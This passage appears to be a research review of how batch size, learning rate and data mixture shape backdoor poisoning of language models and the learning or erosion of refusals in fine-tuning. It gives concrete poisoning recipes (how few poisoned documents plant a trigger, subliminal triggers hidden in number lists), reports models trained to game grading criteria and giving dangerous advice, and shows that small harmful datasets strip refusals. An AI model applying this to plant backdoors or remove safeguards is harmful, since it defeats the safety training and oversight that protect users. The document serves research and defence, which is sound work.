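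Wider spacing also did not obviously hinder learning. At 4 million tokens per batch, a poisoned document would appear about every 6 steps with the smallest dataset and every 260 with the largest. But wide gaps slowed learning in Huang and colleagues' puzzle experiments. The results may differ because the widest gaps here occurred in the largest models, and larger models forgot less between appearances in the puzzle experiments.

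### Packing poisoned examples into batches

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues deliberately packed poisoned examples together. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They measured the attack success rate as the share of prompts containing the trigger that made the model switch.

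The batch size stayed at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, or about 102, 256 or 512 sequences. Poisoned batches occurred at every step, every second step or every fifth step, for 100 steps.

At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor regardless of how often poisoned batches appeared. It needed more when those batches were packed more densely. Denser batches saved only a few steps, so most of the extra poisoned examples were wasted. If they had saved no steps, raising the density from 10% to 50% would have required five times as many examples.

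Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a minimum number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples each step contains. These steps apparently need not be consecutive, since inserting four clean batches between poisoned ones did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues leave the hypothesis for future work. They note that the effect appeared only when batches contained many poisoned examples, which they do not expect in realistic attacks.

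The hypothesis fits the earlier calculations well. With 100 poisoned examples in a batch, their average gradient already has little noise, and another 400 barely change its direction. The batch is past the critical size for the poison, although it may be far from the critical size for ordinary text. Adam, the optimizer EleutherAI used to train Pythia, also does not take a longer step when a batch contains a higher share of poison.

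One result does not fit as well. The model did not need fewer poisoned examples when poisoned batches came only at every fifth step. If only the poison affects a parameter, this wider spacing should let Adam move that parameter about 2.2 (√5) times as far with each poisoned batch, because its running average of squared gradients is smaller. Forgetting during the clean steps may have cancelled the gain.

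A separate test used the most extreme packing, with batches of only poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps of pretraining and used the same low learning rate for each. All three models learned the backdoor within four steps, so the amount of clean data a model had already seen made no difference. The formula they fitted to their Pythia results gives success rates of 14%, 48%, 76% and 90% after one, two, three and four steps, if its variable counts batches. They describe this variable as a count of poisoned samples, but four samples could not have had this effect. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents in the main runs, though the two backdoors are too different for a direct comparison.

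The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of distinct poisoned examples also matters. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes fine-tuning in which every batch was the full dataset of about 900 to 1,000 clean examples plus a handful of poisoned ones. Every step therefore included all the poisoned examples, and every run lasted 100 epochs, or 100 steps. No backdoor formed with four or fewer poisoned examples, but success rose sharply with a few more. The backdoors that did form are also direct evidence that averaging over a whole dataset does not erase a signal present in about 1% of the examples.

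Raising the density of poisoned examples in a batch only partly substitutes for raising the batch size. A larger batch of randomly mixed data has the same share of rare examples, but in the Pythia test the share rose and the poison displaced clean text. In the *Latent Taxonomies* experiment in the previous section, the share fell because the batch grew while the number of inserted sequences stayed constant. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a larger batch with an unchanged mixture.

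Packing is a realistic concern for refusals in fine-tuning. In the first section's example, each larger batch holds about 82 refusals, close to the 102 poisoned examples in the least dense Pythia batches. Only a dozen steps contain refusals at the larger batch size, compared with about 570 at the smaller one. If the hypothesis holds for refusals, training with the larger batch would require more refusals, more epochs or a higher learning rate.

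### Fine-tuning with batches of 32 and 1

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a batch size of 32, for one epoch at a constant learning rate. When the trigger was present, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset.

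Their fitted formula for the attack success rate is

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. A success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. For 80%, the numbers are 30 and 34.

These counts are approximate. The formula cannot exceed 86%, yet one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using a batch size of 1, and fitted a similar formula to the results. That formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success, but they report that the model needed between 50 and 90.

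The GPT-3.5 and Llama results do not isolate the effect of batch size, because the models, learning rates and main backdoors also differed. The Llama runs include some mild packing, where poisoned examples share a step. With 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, an epoch has about 31 steps, and about 20 of them contain poison. With 34 in a dataset of 100,000, nearly every poisoned example has its own step. The attack did not need more poisoned examples in the smaller dataset, so sharing a step with one or two others seems to weaken their effect only slightly.

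The learning rate had a larger effect. In the GPT-3.5 runs with 1,000 examples, raising it 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates. A developer who raises the learning rate along with the batch size could therefore offset some of the effect of taking fewer steps.

The design of the Llama datasets limits what they show about dilution. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. The additional clean data was all harmless instructions, so the poison always made up half of the harmful requests, and the examples most likely to compete with it never outnumbered it. In a normal fine-tuning set, refusals may be outnumbered by the examples that compete with them. Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic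 Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), covered in the next section, shows this with a poison too faint to work alone.

### Where the figure of 250 does not apply

Earlier work described the amount of poison as a percentage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe, and tested whether the backdoors survived. A gibberish backdoor survived when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, but had no clear effect at 0.0001%.

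Every model trained on the same amount of data, so these runs could not show whether count or share mattered, but they do agree with the later result. The models saw a million poisoned tokens at 0.001% and 100,000 at 0.0001%. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000, both within that range. The match is rough because the poisoned documents differed and Zhang and colleagues measured success only after further training. Zhang and colleagues used the standard OLMo settings. If those included the usual batch of about 4 million tokens, an average batch at the 0.001% rate contained only about 40 poisoned tokens.

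More complicated behaviors need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents. After post-training, the backdoor appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate with 50,000 documents, it appeared on 20%. There was only one run at each rate, but the result is far from what we would expect if 250 documents were always enough. Anthropic, which collaborated on Souly and colleagues' study, says that study's finding is about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

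*SilentCall* (2026) also supports the view that count matters, but its threshold is much higher. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that affected how the model used software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. A developer therefore cannot take 250 as the number of safety documents a model needs. The poisoning results suggest that adding clean data may not change the required number much, at least when the clean data does not teach the opposite.

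### Later clean training

A backdoor can fade after the model sees its last poisoned example. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly. In one test that began with five fully poisoned batches, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, similar to how the invented facts faded in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

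The packing of the poisoned documents also affected how quickly the backdoor faded, but the three mixtures followed no clear order. One lost more of its effect than another at first but retained more after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion from these three cases. They also did not compare batch sizes during the clean training, so the results do not show whether a larger batch would preserve a backdoor for more tokens.

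In fine-tuning, the order of the data mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Putting the poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them, but 20 were not enough. Random mixing was the most reliable. Poisoned examples at the end did much worse when the learning rate declined during training, because the steps were so small by then.

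Training directly against the backdoor removed it much faster than ordinary pretraining did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples in batches of 8 brought it nearly to zero in 250 steps. Ordinary pretraining had only weakened the backdoor after 1,700 steps on about 1.7 million sequences.

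This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training while their backdoor for harmful requests did not, even at 0.1% of the data. Safety training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed only the second backdoor. The effect of rare refusals early in training could be undone in the same way if later data contains compliant answers to similar requests.

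### A theory of poisoning without batch size

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how much poisoned data harms a model's predictions of clean text, not whether a backdoor works. They trained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared each poisoned model with a clean one. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. The exponent a was generally not a whole number and changed with model size and during training.

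If the clean model is at the minimum of its loss, a small share ε of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the shift. This simple argument would give an exponent of 2. To get other exponents, Halder and colleagues use a regression model in which a few rare examples carry very large signals and a cutoff limits the influence of any one example. A higher cutoff preserves more of the signal in rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence.

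Suppose the probability that a signal exceeds size t is t^(−q), and let ε be the poisoned share of the data. With the best cutoff, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when there are only a few examples per parameter, and as ε^(2−2/q) when data is plentiful. For q = 2, these are √ε and ε. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second, rather than the ten-thousandth expected from the simple argument.

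The difference comes from how many clean examples affect each parameter. When data is plentiful, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones at every parameter and dilute their effect. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate a parameter, so lowering the poisoning rate reduces the number of parameters affected but not the damage to each. A trigger that never appears in clean text resembles the scarce-data case, which may partly explain why more clean data did not protect Souly and colleagues' models. However, Halder and colleagues did not model backdoors, and they present the link between their theory and real language models as a hypothesis.

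Batch size does not appear in the theory, which assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, without noise, and measures training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Halder and colleagues' language-model runs all used batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Batch size could still matter through training time. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps, which shortens training time unless the learning rate rises in proportion. In the theory, the poison's influence grows as training time raised to a power between 0 and 1, so a shorter training time would weaken the poison, but the model would also learn less from the clean data.

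## Diluted poison in fine-tuning: when a larger batch made the backdoor appear

Souly and colleagues did not vary the overall batch size in their packing experiments. Clarke and colleagues varied it in fine-tuning while keeping the mixture of poisoned and clean examples the same, and their backdoor appeared only at the two largest batch sizes. This is again indirect evidence about refusals, because their poisoned examples are unusual in never showing the behavior that the model learns, while refusal examples do show the model refusing.

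### Learning German from lists of numbers

The experiment starts from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible relation to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told the teacher, Qwen3-8B (an open model with 8 billion parameters), to answer everything in German. They then asked it to continue a series of numbers, using prompts that began with the name Michael, and it replied with lists such as 753, 918, 426. They discarded any reply that wasn't just 5 to 10 integers, so the poisoned examples contain no German. The same model wrote the clean lists without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name.

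The researchers fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, for ten epochs with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then asked it for things such as a short story or a fun fact, with and without the name Michael in the request, and counted how many answers were in German.

A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that didn't. The extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4%. With 15,000 poisoned lists, a smaller Google model, Gemma-3-4b-it, went from 0% to 98.7%.

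### Why clean examples help

In the poisoned examples, the request for numbers always appears with the name Michael, so the examples don't show which of the two goes with the teacher's leaning towards German. Clarke and colleagues propose that fine-tuning then attaches this trait to the request, because the request is a much stronger feature of the prompt than the name and a smaller change to the model is enough. This would explain why a question about the weather, which contains no request for numbers, produces no German. Clean examples contain the request without the trait, which leaves only the name to account for the difference.

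They put this into a regression with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. To stop the student from drifting far from the original model, they add a penalty, which works like a set of extra examples without the trait: *a* of them contain only the task and *c* only the trigger. On a chat prompt with the trigger, the student should show a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

of the teacher's trait, where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. They chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72% is no test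 of the formula.

The formula's general form is easier to check. It implies that unrelated clean data should have no effect, and the student gave no German answers when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. It also implies that there should be no backdoor without a trigger, and removing the trigger names gave a backdoor rate of 0% in all nine settings tested.

Measurements inside the network also fit these results. Clarke and colleagues measured how far each student's internal state had moved in the direction produced by the German instruction, which itself moves the state by 736 units. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, while a student trained on the mixture had moved by 600 for Michael and about 30 for other names.

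### Five batch sizes

Those runs all used batches of 128. For the batch-size test, Clarke and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned lists to 500, close to the smallest number that worked, and mixed them with 100,000 clean ones. They trained Qwen3-8B for ten epochs, with three runs at each batch size. The last column of the table shows each run's highest rate of German answers to Michael after any epoch. The step counts are calculated from the size of the dataset.

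| Batch size | Poisoned examples per batch | Steps | Steps with at least one poisoned example | Highest rate in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 62,800 | 4,820 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 32 | 0.16 | 31,400 | 4,630 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | 15,700 | 4,290 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 7,860 | 3,700 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | 1.27 | 3,930 | 2,830 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

The runs with small batches failed to learn the backdoor, even though they took 2 to 16 times as many steps as the runs with larger batches, and more steps that contained poison. A shortage of poisoned steps therefore cannot explain this failure, though it might explain why densely packed poison was wasteful in the previous section.

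Chance is a more serious worry, since only three of the 15 runs learned the backdoor to any real extent. If every small-batch run had the one-in-three chance of success seen at a batch size of 128, the chance of all nine failing would be about 3%. So the model was probably less likely to learn the backdoor with small batches. The threshold batch size is much less certain. Clarke and colleagues trained with 500 poisoned lists, 100,000 clean ones and a batch size of 128 in three separate tests, and the highest rates averaged 21%, 10% and 3%.

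The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Clarke and colleagues list a single value, 0.0008, for their number experiments with Qwen3-8B, and do not mention rescaling it for this test. If they kept it fixed, the small-batch runs did not have the kind of undertraining that affected large-batch runs in several earlier experiments. The Adam calculation in the second section implies that a parameter affected only by the poison would then move about six times as far with batches of 16 as with batches of 256.

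The learning rate may instead have been too high for the small-batch runs. Adam takes steps of similar length whether a batch's gradient is clean or noisy, so at a fixed rate a batch size of 16 produces many long steps in poor directions. The square-root rule would have lowered the rate from 0.0008 at a batch size of 128 to about 0.0003 at 16. However, the learning rate decayed towards zero during each run, which should have reduced the noise by the later epochs. Repeating the runs at a batch size of 16 with several lower rates would take little compute and would show whether the learning rate was the cause.

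Even the largest batch here is small for this subject. With a batch of 8,192, the larger size in the first section's example, the same mixture would put about 41 poisoned lists in every batch, but ten epochs would take only about 120 steps. The benefit of moving from 16 to 256 could easily reverse well before batches got that large.

### Does each batch need a poisoned example?

A batch of 201 examples from this mixture holds one poisoned list on average, and Clarke and colleagues note that the backdoor first appeared near that batch size. They also tested the idea by keeping the batch size at 128 and varying the amount of clean data, always using 500 poisoned lists and running each setting twice.

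| Poisoned examples per batch | Clean examples | First run's highest rate | Second run's highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.51 | 25,000 | 10% | 24% |
| 1.27 | 50,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.64 | 100,000 | 0% | 6% |
| 0.32 | 200,000 | 0% | 2% |

The two tests gave similar results. At 1.27 poisoned lists per batch, the average was about 17% in the first and 16% in the second, and at 0.32 there was almost no effect in either. The regression doesn't include batches, so it cannot produce this decline. With its illustrative constants, L stays at about 25% as the number of clean examples rises from 25,000 to 200,000.

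But the total number of poisoned examples also mattered, not only the number per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, every run reached between 42% and 62%, even when 400,000 clean lists diluted them to an average of 0.48 per batch. With 400 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, the average was slightly higher, at 0.51, but all three runs stayed at 0%.

In another experiment in the paper, the average number of poisoned examples per batch was even further below one. The poisoned examples give Michael archaic bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples give other users names from the same book that are still in use. The trait is answering unrelated questions as if in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples and a batch size of 16, batches averaged 0.47 poisoned examples, and Qwen3-8B showed the trait in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. When 2% of 5,000 examples were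 poisoned, batches averaged 0.32 poisoned examples, and the average rate was still at least 39%. These runs used a learning rate of 0.0002, a quarter of the one in the number experiments. This fits the suspicion that the small batches in the German test needed a lower learning rate, though the tasks differ too much to prove it.

One poisoned example per batch therefore looks like a rough threshold for poison that is barely sufficient, rather than a general requirement. It is also unclear whether the threshold reflects the poison's density or its spacing, because both tests changed the two together. An average of 0.08 poisoned examples per batch means a gap of about 12 steps between them. The model could be forgetting a weak trace during the gaps, as small models did with rare puzzles in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the batch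 size and mixture fixed and comparing evenly spaced poison with clustered poison.

### Faint and open signals

Backdoors can work at far lower densities when the poisoned examples show the target behavior openly. In Souly and colleagues' largest Llama datasets, about 34 poisoned examples gave an 80% success rate, even though one appeared only about once every 90 batches of 32.

A larger batch can instead weaken such backdoors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three models that write short descriptions of code. Each poisoned example had a trigger in the code and the attacker's sentence in place of the description. With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32.

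Wang and colleagues suggest that clean examples dilute the poison less in a small batch. Undertraining probably also contributed to the fall in attack success as batches grew, since they give one default learning rate, and ten epochs took about 3,100 steps at a batch size of 32, compared with 100,000 at a batch size of 1. The quality of ordinary descriptions also declined with larger batches. One model trained on clean data scored 18.3 on a standard measure at a batch size of 1, but 2.7 at 32. The other two models lost much less, so undertraining may not explain all of the fall in attack success.

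Neither Wang and colleagues nor Clarke and colleagues mention rescaling the learning rate, yet they report opposite results. This may be because the signal in each example differs in strength. A model gives the attacker's sentence a very low probability after the trigger, so the gradient is large and nearly every poisoned example pushes the weights the same way. Lists written under a German instruction look almost like any other lists, so most of the gradient from one list reflects which numbers happen to be in it.

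A faint signal needs a lot of averaging before it becomes reliable. Suppose poisoned lists push the model towards German with an average strength of 0.05, and the push varies between lists with a standard deviation of 1. A single list then points away from German 48% of the time. The average of 100 lists points the wrong way 31% of the time, and the average of 500 lists 13% of the time. An open example with a strength of 5 would almost never point the wrong way.

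This helps explain why the German backdoor needs hundreds of poisoned examples while an open one needs a few dozen, but it doesn't fully explain why batch size should matter. Many short steps average out noise as well as one large batch does if the model changes little between them. With long steps the model changes more, which is another reason to suspect the fixed learning rate.

The choice of optimizer seemed to matter even more than batch size. When Clarke and colleagues used AdamW to train Gemma on 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists, it answered Michael in German 88% to 98% of the time. It never did so when they used plain gradient descent, at any of three learning rates. In the bird-name experiment, the model did pick up a little of the 19th-century manner from plain gradient descent, but showed it about as often for Michael (8.8%) as for other prompts (10.1%).

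Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on student models that learned traits such as a fondness for cats from a teacher's number lists. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts largely like a fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector. Gradients from the teacher's lists contain a small but consistent component in that direction. Under plain gradient descent, a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominate each update and outweigh that component, but Adam scales those parameters down. When Blank and colleagues froze the 10% of parameters that Adam scales down most and gave all the others the same scale, the student still acquired the trait, so Adam seems to matter because it suppresses the outliers.

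However, plain gradient descent may have just needed a higher learning rate. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, with LoRA, plain gradient descent transferred preferences for two animals at least as strongly as AdamW did, and that its best learning rate was several hundred times larger than AdamW's. The highest rate that Clarke and colleagues tried was only 100 times the one they used for AdamW, and they acknowledge that their runs may have had too little training. Blank and colleagues used a better control by matching the training loss between optimizers, but a low loss on number lists does not guarantee that the model has learned the faintest pattern in them. The evidence still shows that AdamW finds the signal at ordinary settings, but it no longer supports the stronger claim that faint signals require an adaptive optimizer.

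Whether a model picks up a faint signal can also depend on the LoRA rank and the prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which sets how many independent directions each can change. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when all the weights were trained. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

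The German backdoor was more robust in some respects. Clarke and colleagues found that it transferred at every rank they tried from 1 to 64. It also transferred when they trained all the weights, though six of those nine runs later fell back to 0%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent but not with AdamW. Because the results are this sensitive to the setup, the numerical value of a batch-size threshold measured on one model, task and learning rate should not be applied to refusals.

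### Auditing a rare subset

Dilution can also strengthen a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues used a dataset of harmless tasks in which the assistant games the stated grading criterion, for example by stuffing a definition with jargon when the grade depends on the proportion of technical terms. They gave these examples an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that requests the unwanted behavior during training so that the model will not show it without the prompt. The clean examples used for dilution were the original model's answers to other tasks from the same dataset, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

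The trained models then answered unrelated questions, and another model judged the answers. Under the inoculation prompt, models trained on the reward-hacking examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When these examples made up only 20% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. Some of those answers were dangerous, such as advice to wait and see after a child may have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%.

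Every training set had 970 examples and every run took 40 steps, so neither extra data nor extra training can explain the increase. The rates come from each run's worst epoch, which inflates them slightly. At a batch size of 128, each batch held about 26 reward-hacking examples, so this result is not evidence about very low densities.

A developer who trained a test model on the reward-hacking subset alone, or tested the final model only under the ordinary prompt, would see almost no harmful behavior. The problem can appear even when the clean data is not a close match. Replacing it with a common set of general instructions gave 9.7%, although mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no higher than the subset alone. Openly harmful data is easier to catch by training on it alone. After training on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and no clean data, a model gave misaligned answers 54% of the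 time. When the advice came with a trigger, adding clean data mostly confined the behavior to prompts containing the trigger.

Leaving out the contrast is not a good remedy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* attributes two failures of inoculation prompts to the lack of contrast: the unwanted trait appears under other prompts, and wanted traits partly disappear. Its method includes safe examples without the prompt, and repeating a small number of them works even when they make up as little as 1% of the unique data. This contrast protects ordinary prompts, but in Clarke and colleagues' experiment it also strengthened the bad behavior under the training prompt.

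Auditors of a rare subset should therefore train a test model on the subset mixed with ordinary examples of the same kind, then prompt it with and without any name, template or system prompt that appears only in the subset. They should also use the batch size and learning rate planned for the real run. In the German experiment, a test at a batch size of 64 would have shown no backdoor, but the models in two of the three runs at 256 learned it from the same data.

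## Refusal, honesty and red-team examples in fine-tuning

Several groups have studied refusals directly in experiments, and three of them also varied the batch size. The experiments address two problems. The first is that a model that already refuses dangerous requests may stop doing so when a developer fine-tunes it on ordinary data. The second is whether a model that has never learned to refuse can learn to do so from a small number of examples in a large dataset. The batch-size comparisons all concern the first problem. A larger batch may help a model keep refusing, for a reason that would also make refusals harder to learn.

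### A few hundred refusals among 20,000 instructions

In 2023, many open language models answered almost any request because their fine-tuning data contained few or no refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many refusals it took to change that. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they turned questions from a red-team dataset into instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of which were refusals. Every run used LoRA, a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.0001 and four epochs.

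Without safety examples, the model responded unsafely to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. The table shows what changed as the number of safety examples grew. The shares and the numbers per batch are calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Safety examples | Share of the data | Safety examples per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6 | Harmfulness begins to fall |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% | 3.1 to 6.1 | Harmfulness is substantially lower |
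| 2,000 | 9.1% | 11.6 | More than half of the responses to harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts are overcautious |

Bianchi and colleagues also trained a separate model to rate responses from 0 (harmless) to 4. With 500 safety examples, the average score on malicious instructions was 1.22, compared with 1.65 for MPT-7b-chat, another open model of about the same size. Accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions hardly changed, at 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

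The overcautious responses appeared in a test of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Contrast was similarly missing from the German-backdoor experiments, where the poisoned examples alone did not show which part of the prompt mattered.

With 100 safety examples, about 53% of the batches contained none, and harmfulness still fell, so safety examples do not have to be in every batch to have an effect. But all of these runs used the same batch size and took roughly 600 to 700 steps. At a batch size of 8,192, four epochs of the version with 500 safety examples would take ten steps.

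Bianchi and colleagues chose the final version of each model by its loss on 500 validation examples drawn at random from the training set. In the runs with 100 safety examples, only two or three of the validation examples would have been safety examples, so how well the model refused had almost no effect on the choice. They found similar results with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, but did not establish whether the number of refusal examples a model needs stays constant as models grow, as the number of poisoned documents roughly did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

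### Refusals lost during harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that already refused harmful requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for one epoch on popular datasets with no harmful intent, then counted how many of its responses to harmful requests GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

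| Model | Dataset | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.00002. In a further test on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and reduced the batch size to 64, 32 and 16. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses. The researchers suggest that larger and less stable updates pushed the model further from its safety training.

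The number of steps is another possible cause. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so an epoch takes about 390 steps at a batch size of 128 and 3,100 at 16. At the same learning rate, the model can drift further with the smaller batch because it is updated many more times. However, Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs did not necessarily make the model more harmful, which is evidence against a simple link between steps and damage. They think overfitting eventually made the model worse at answering harmful requests too.

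A few steps can also be enough to weaken a model's refusals if every step pushes it away from refusing. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. All ten fitted into one batch, so five epochs took five steps, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 50%.

### Larger batches at a fixed learning rate

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the damage fine-tuning does to safety comes from poorly chosen training settings. They fine-tuned two Llama models on Dolly and varied the settings in separate sweeps.

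| Model | Batch sizes | Learning rates | Gradient accumulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16, 64, 256 | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16, 32 | 0.00000002 to 0.000002 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

One fine-tuning study counted a response to a harmful request as unsafe if it contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases. Changing the training settings reduced the share of unsafe responses from 16.0% to 4.6%. Larger batches, lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation all helped. Gradient accumulation also increases the effective batch size, so the batch-size and accumulation sweeps tested much the same thing.

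Kim and colleagues trained the slower settings for more epochs and compared the models on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, to check that the safer models had not simply learned less. The scores were similar, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models could follow instructions before fine-tuning, so a model that had barely changed could still do well. The extra epochs also did not equalize the number of training steps. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one epoch takes about 900 steps at a batch size of 16, while five epochs take only about 280 at 256.

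The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the batch size. When Kim and colleagues used 15,000 examples from the instruction dataset ORCA instead of Dolly, none of the responses were unsafe, and the MT-Bench score was higher (4.8 against 3.9). A developer whose ordinary data resembles ORCA might therefore see no effect of batch size on refusals, because fine-tuning would not weaken them.

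Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original parameters within which the model still refuses. Small batches and high learning rates make it easier to leave this region. Their own remedy keeps a running average of the parameters during fine-tuning:

average after a step = m × previous average + (1 − m) × current parameters,

where m is a number between 0 and 1. The average starts from the original model, and developers release it in place of the final parameters. This reduced unsafe responses to about 3% without any safety data. Averaging over steps removes noise, as a larger batch does, but it also holds the model closer to its starting point, so the result does not show which of the two protects refusals.

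### Smaller batches at a low learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) seem to give the opposite advice, recommending a lower learning rate together with a smaller batch. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, software tool calls or bar-exam questions. For each task, they tried batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 with seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and ran each combination three times. They then tested nine abilities the model had before fine-tuning, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

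Above a certain learning rate, the model forgot much of what it had known, and the effect of batch size varied from task to task. Below that rate, a batch size of 16 nearly matched or beat larger sizes on the new task, without causing more forgetting than they did. Joshi and colleagues attribute the better learning to the larger number of updates that smaller batches give in two epochs. They also tried a search that starts at a batch size of 16 and moves up only if the next size does better, and it stayed at 16 on all three tasks.

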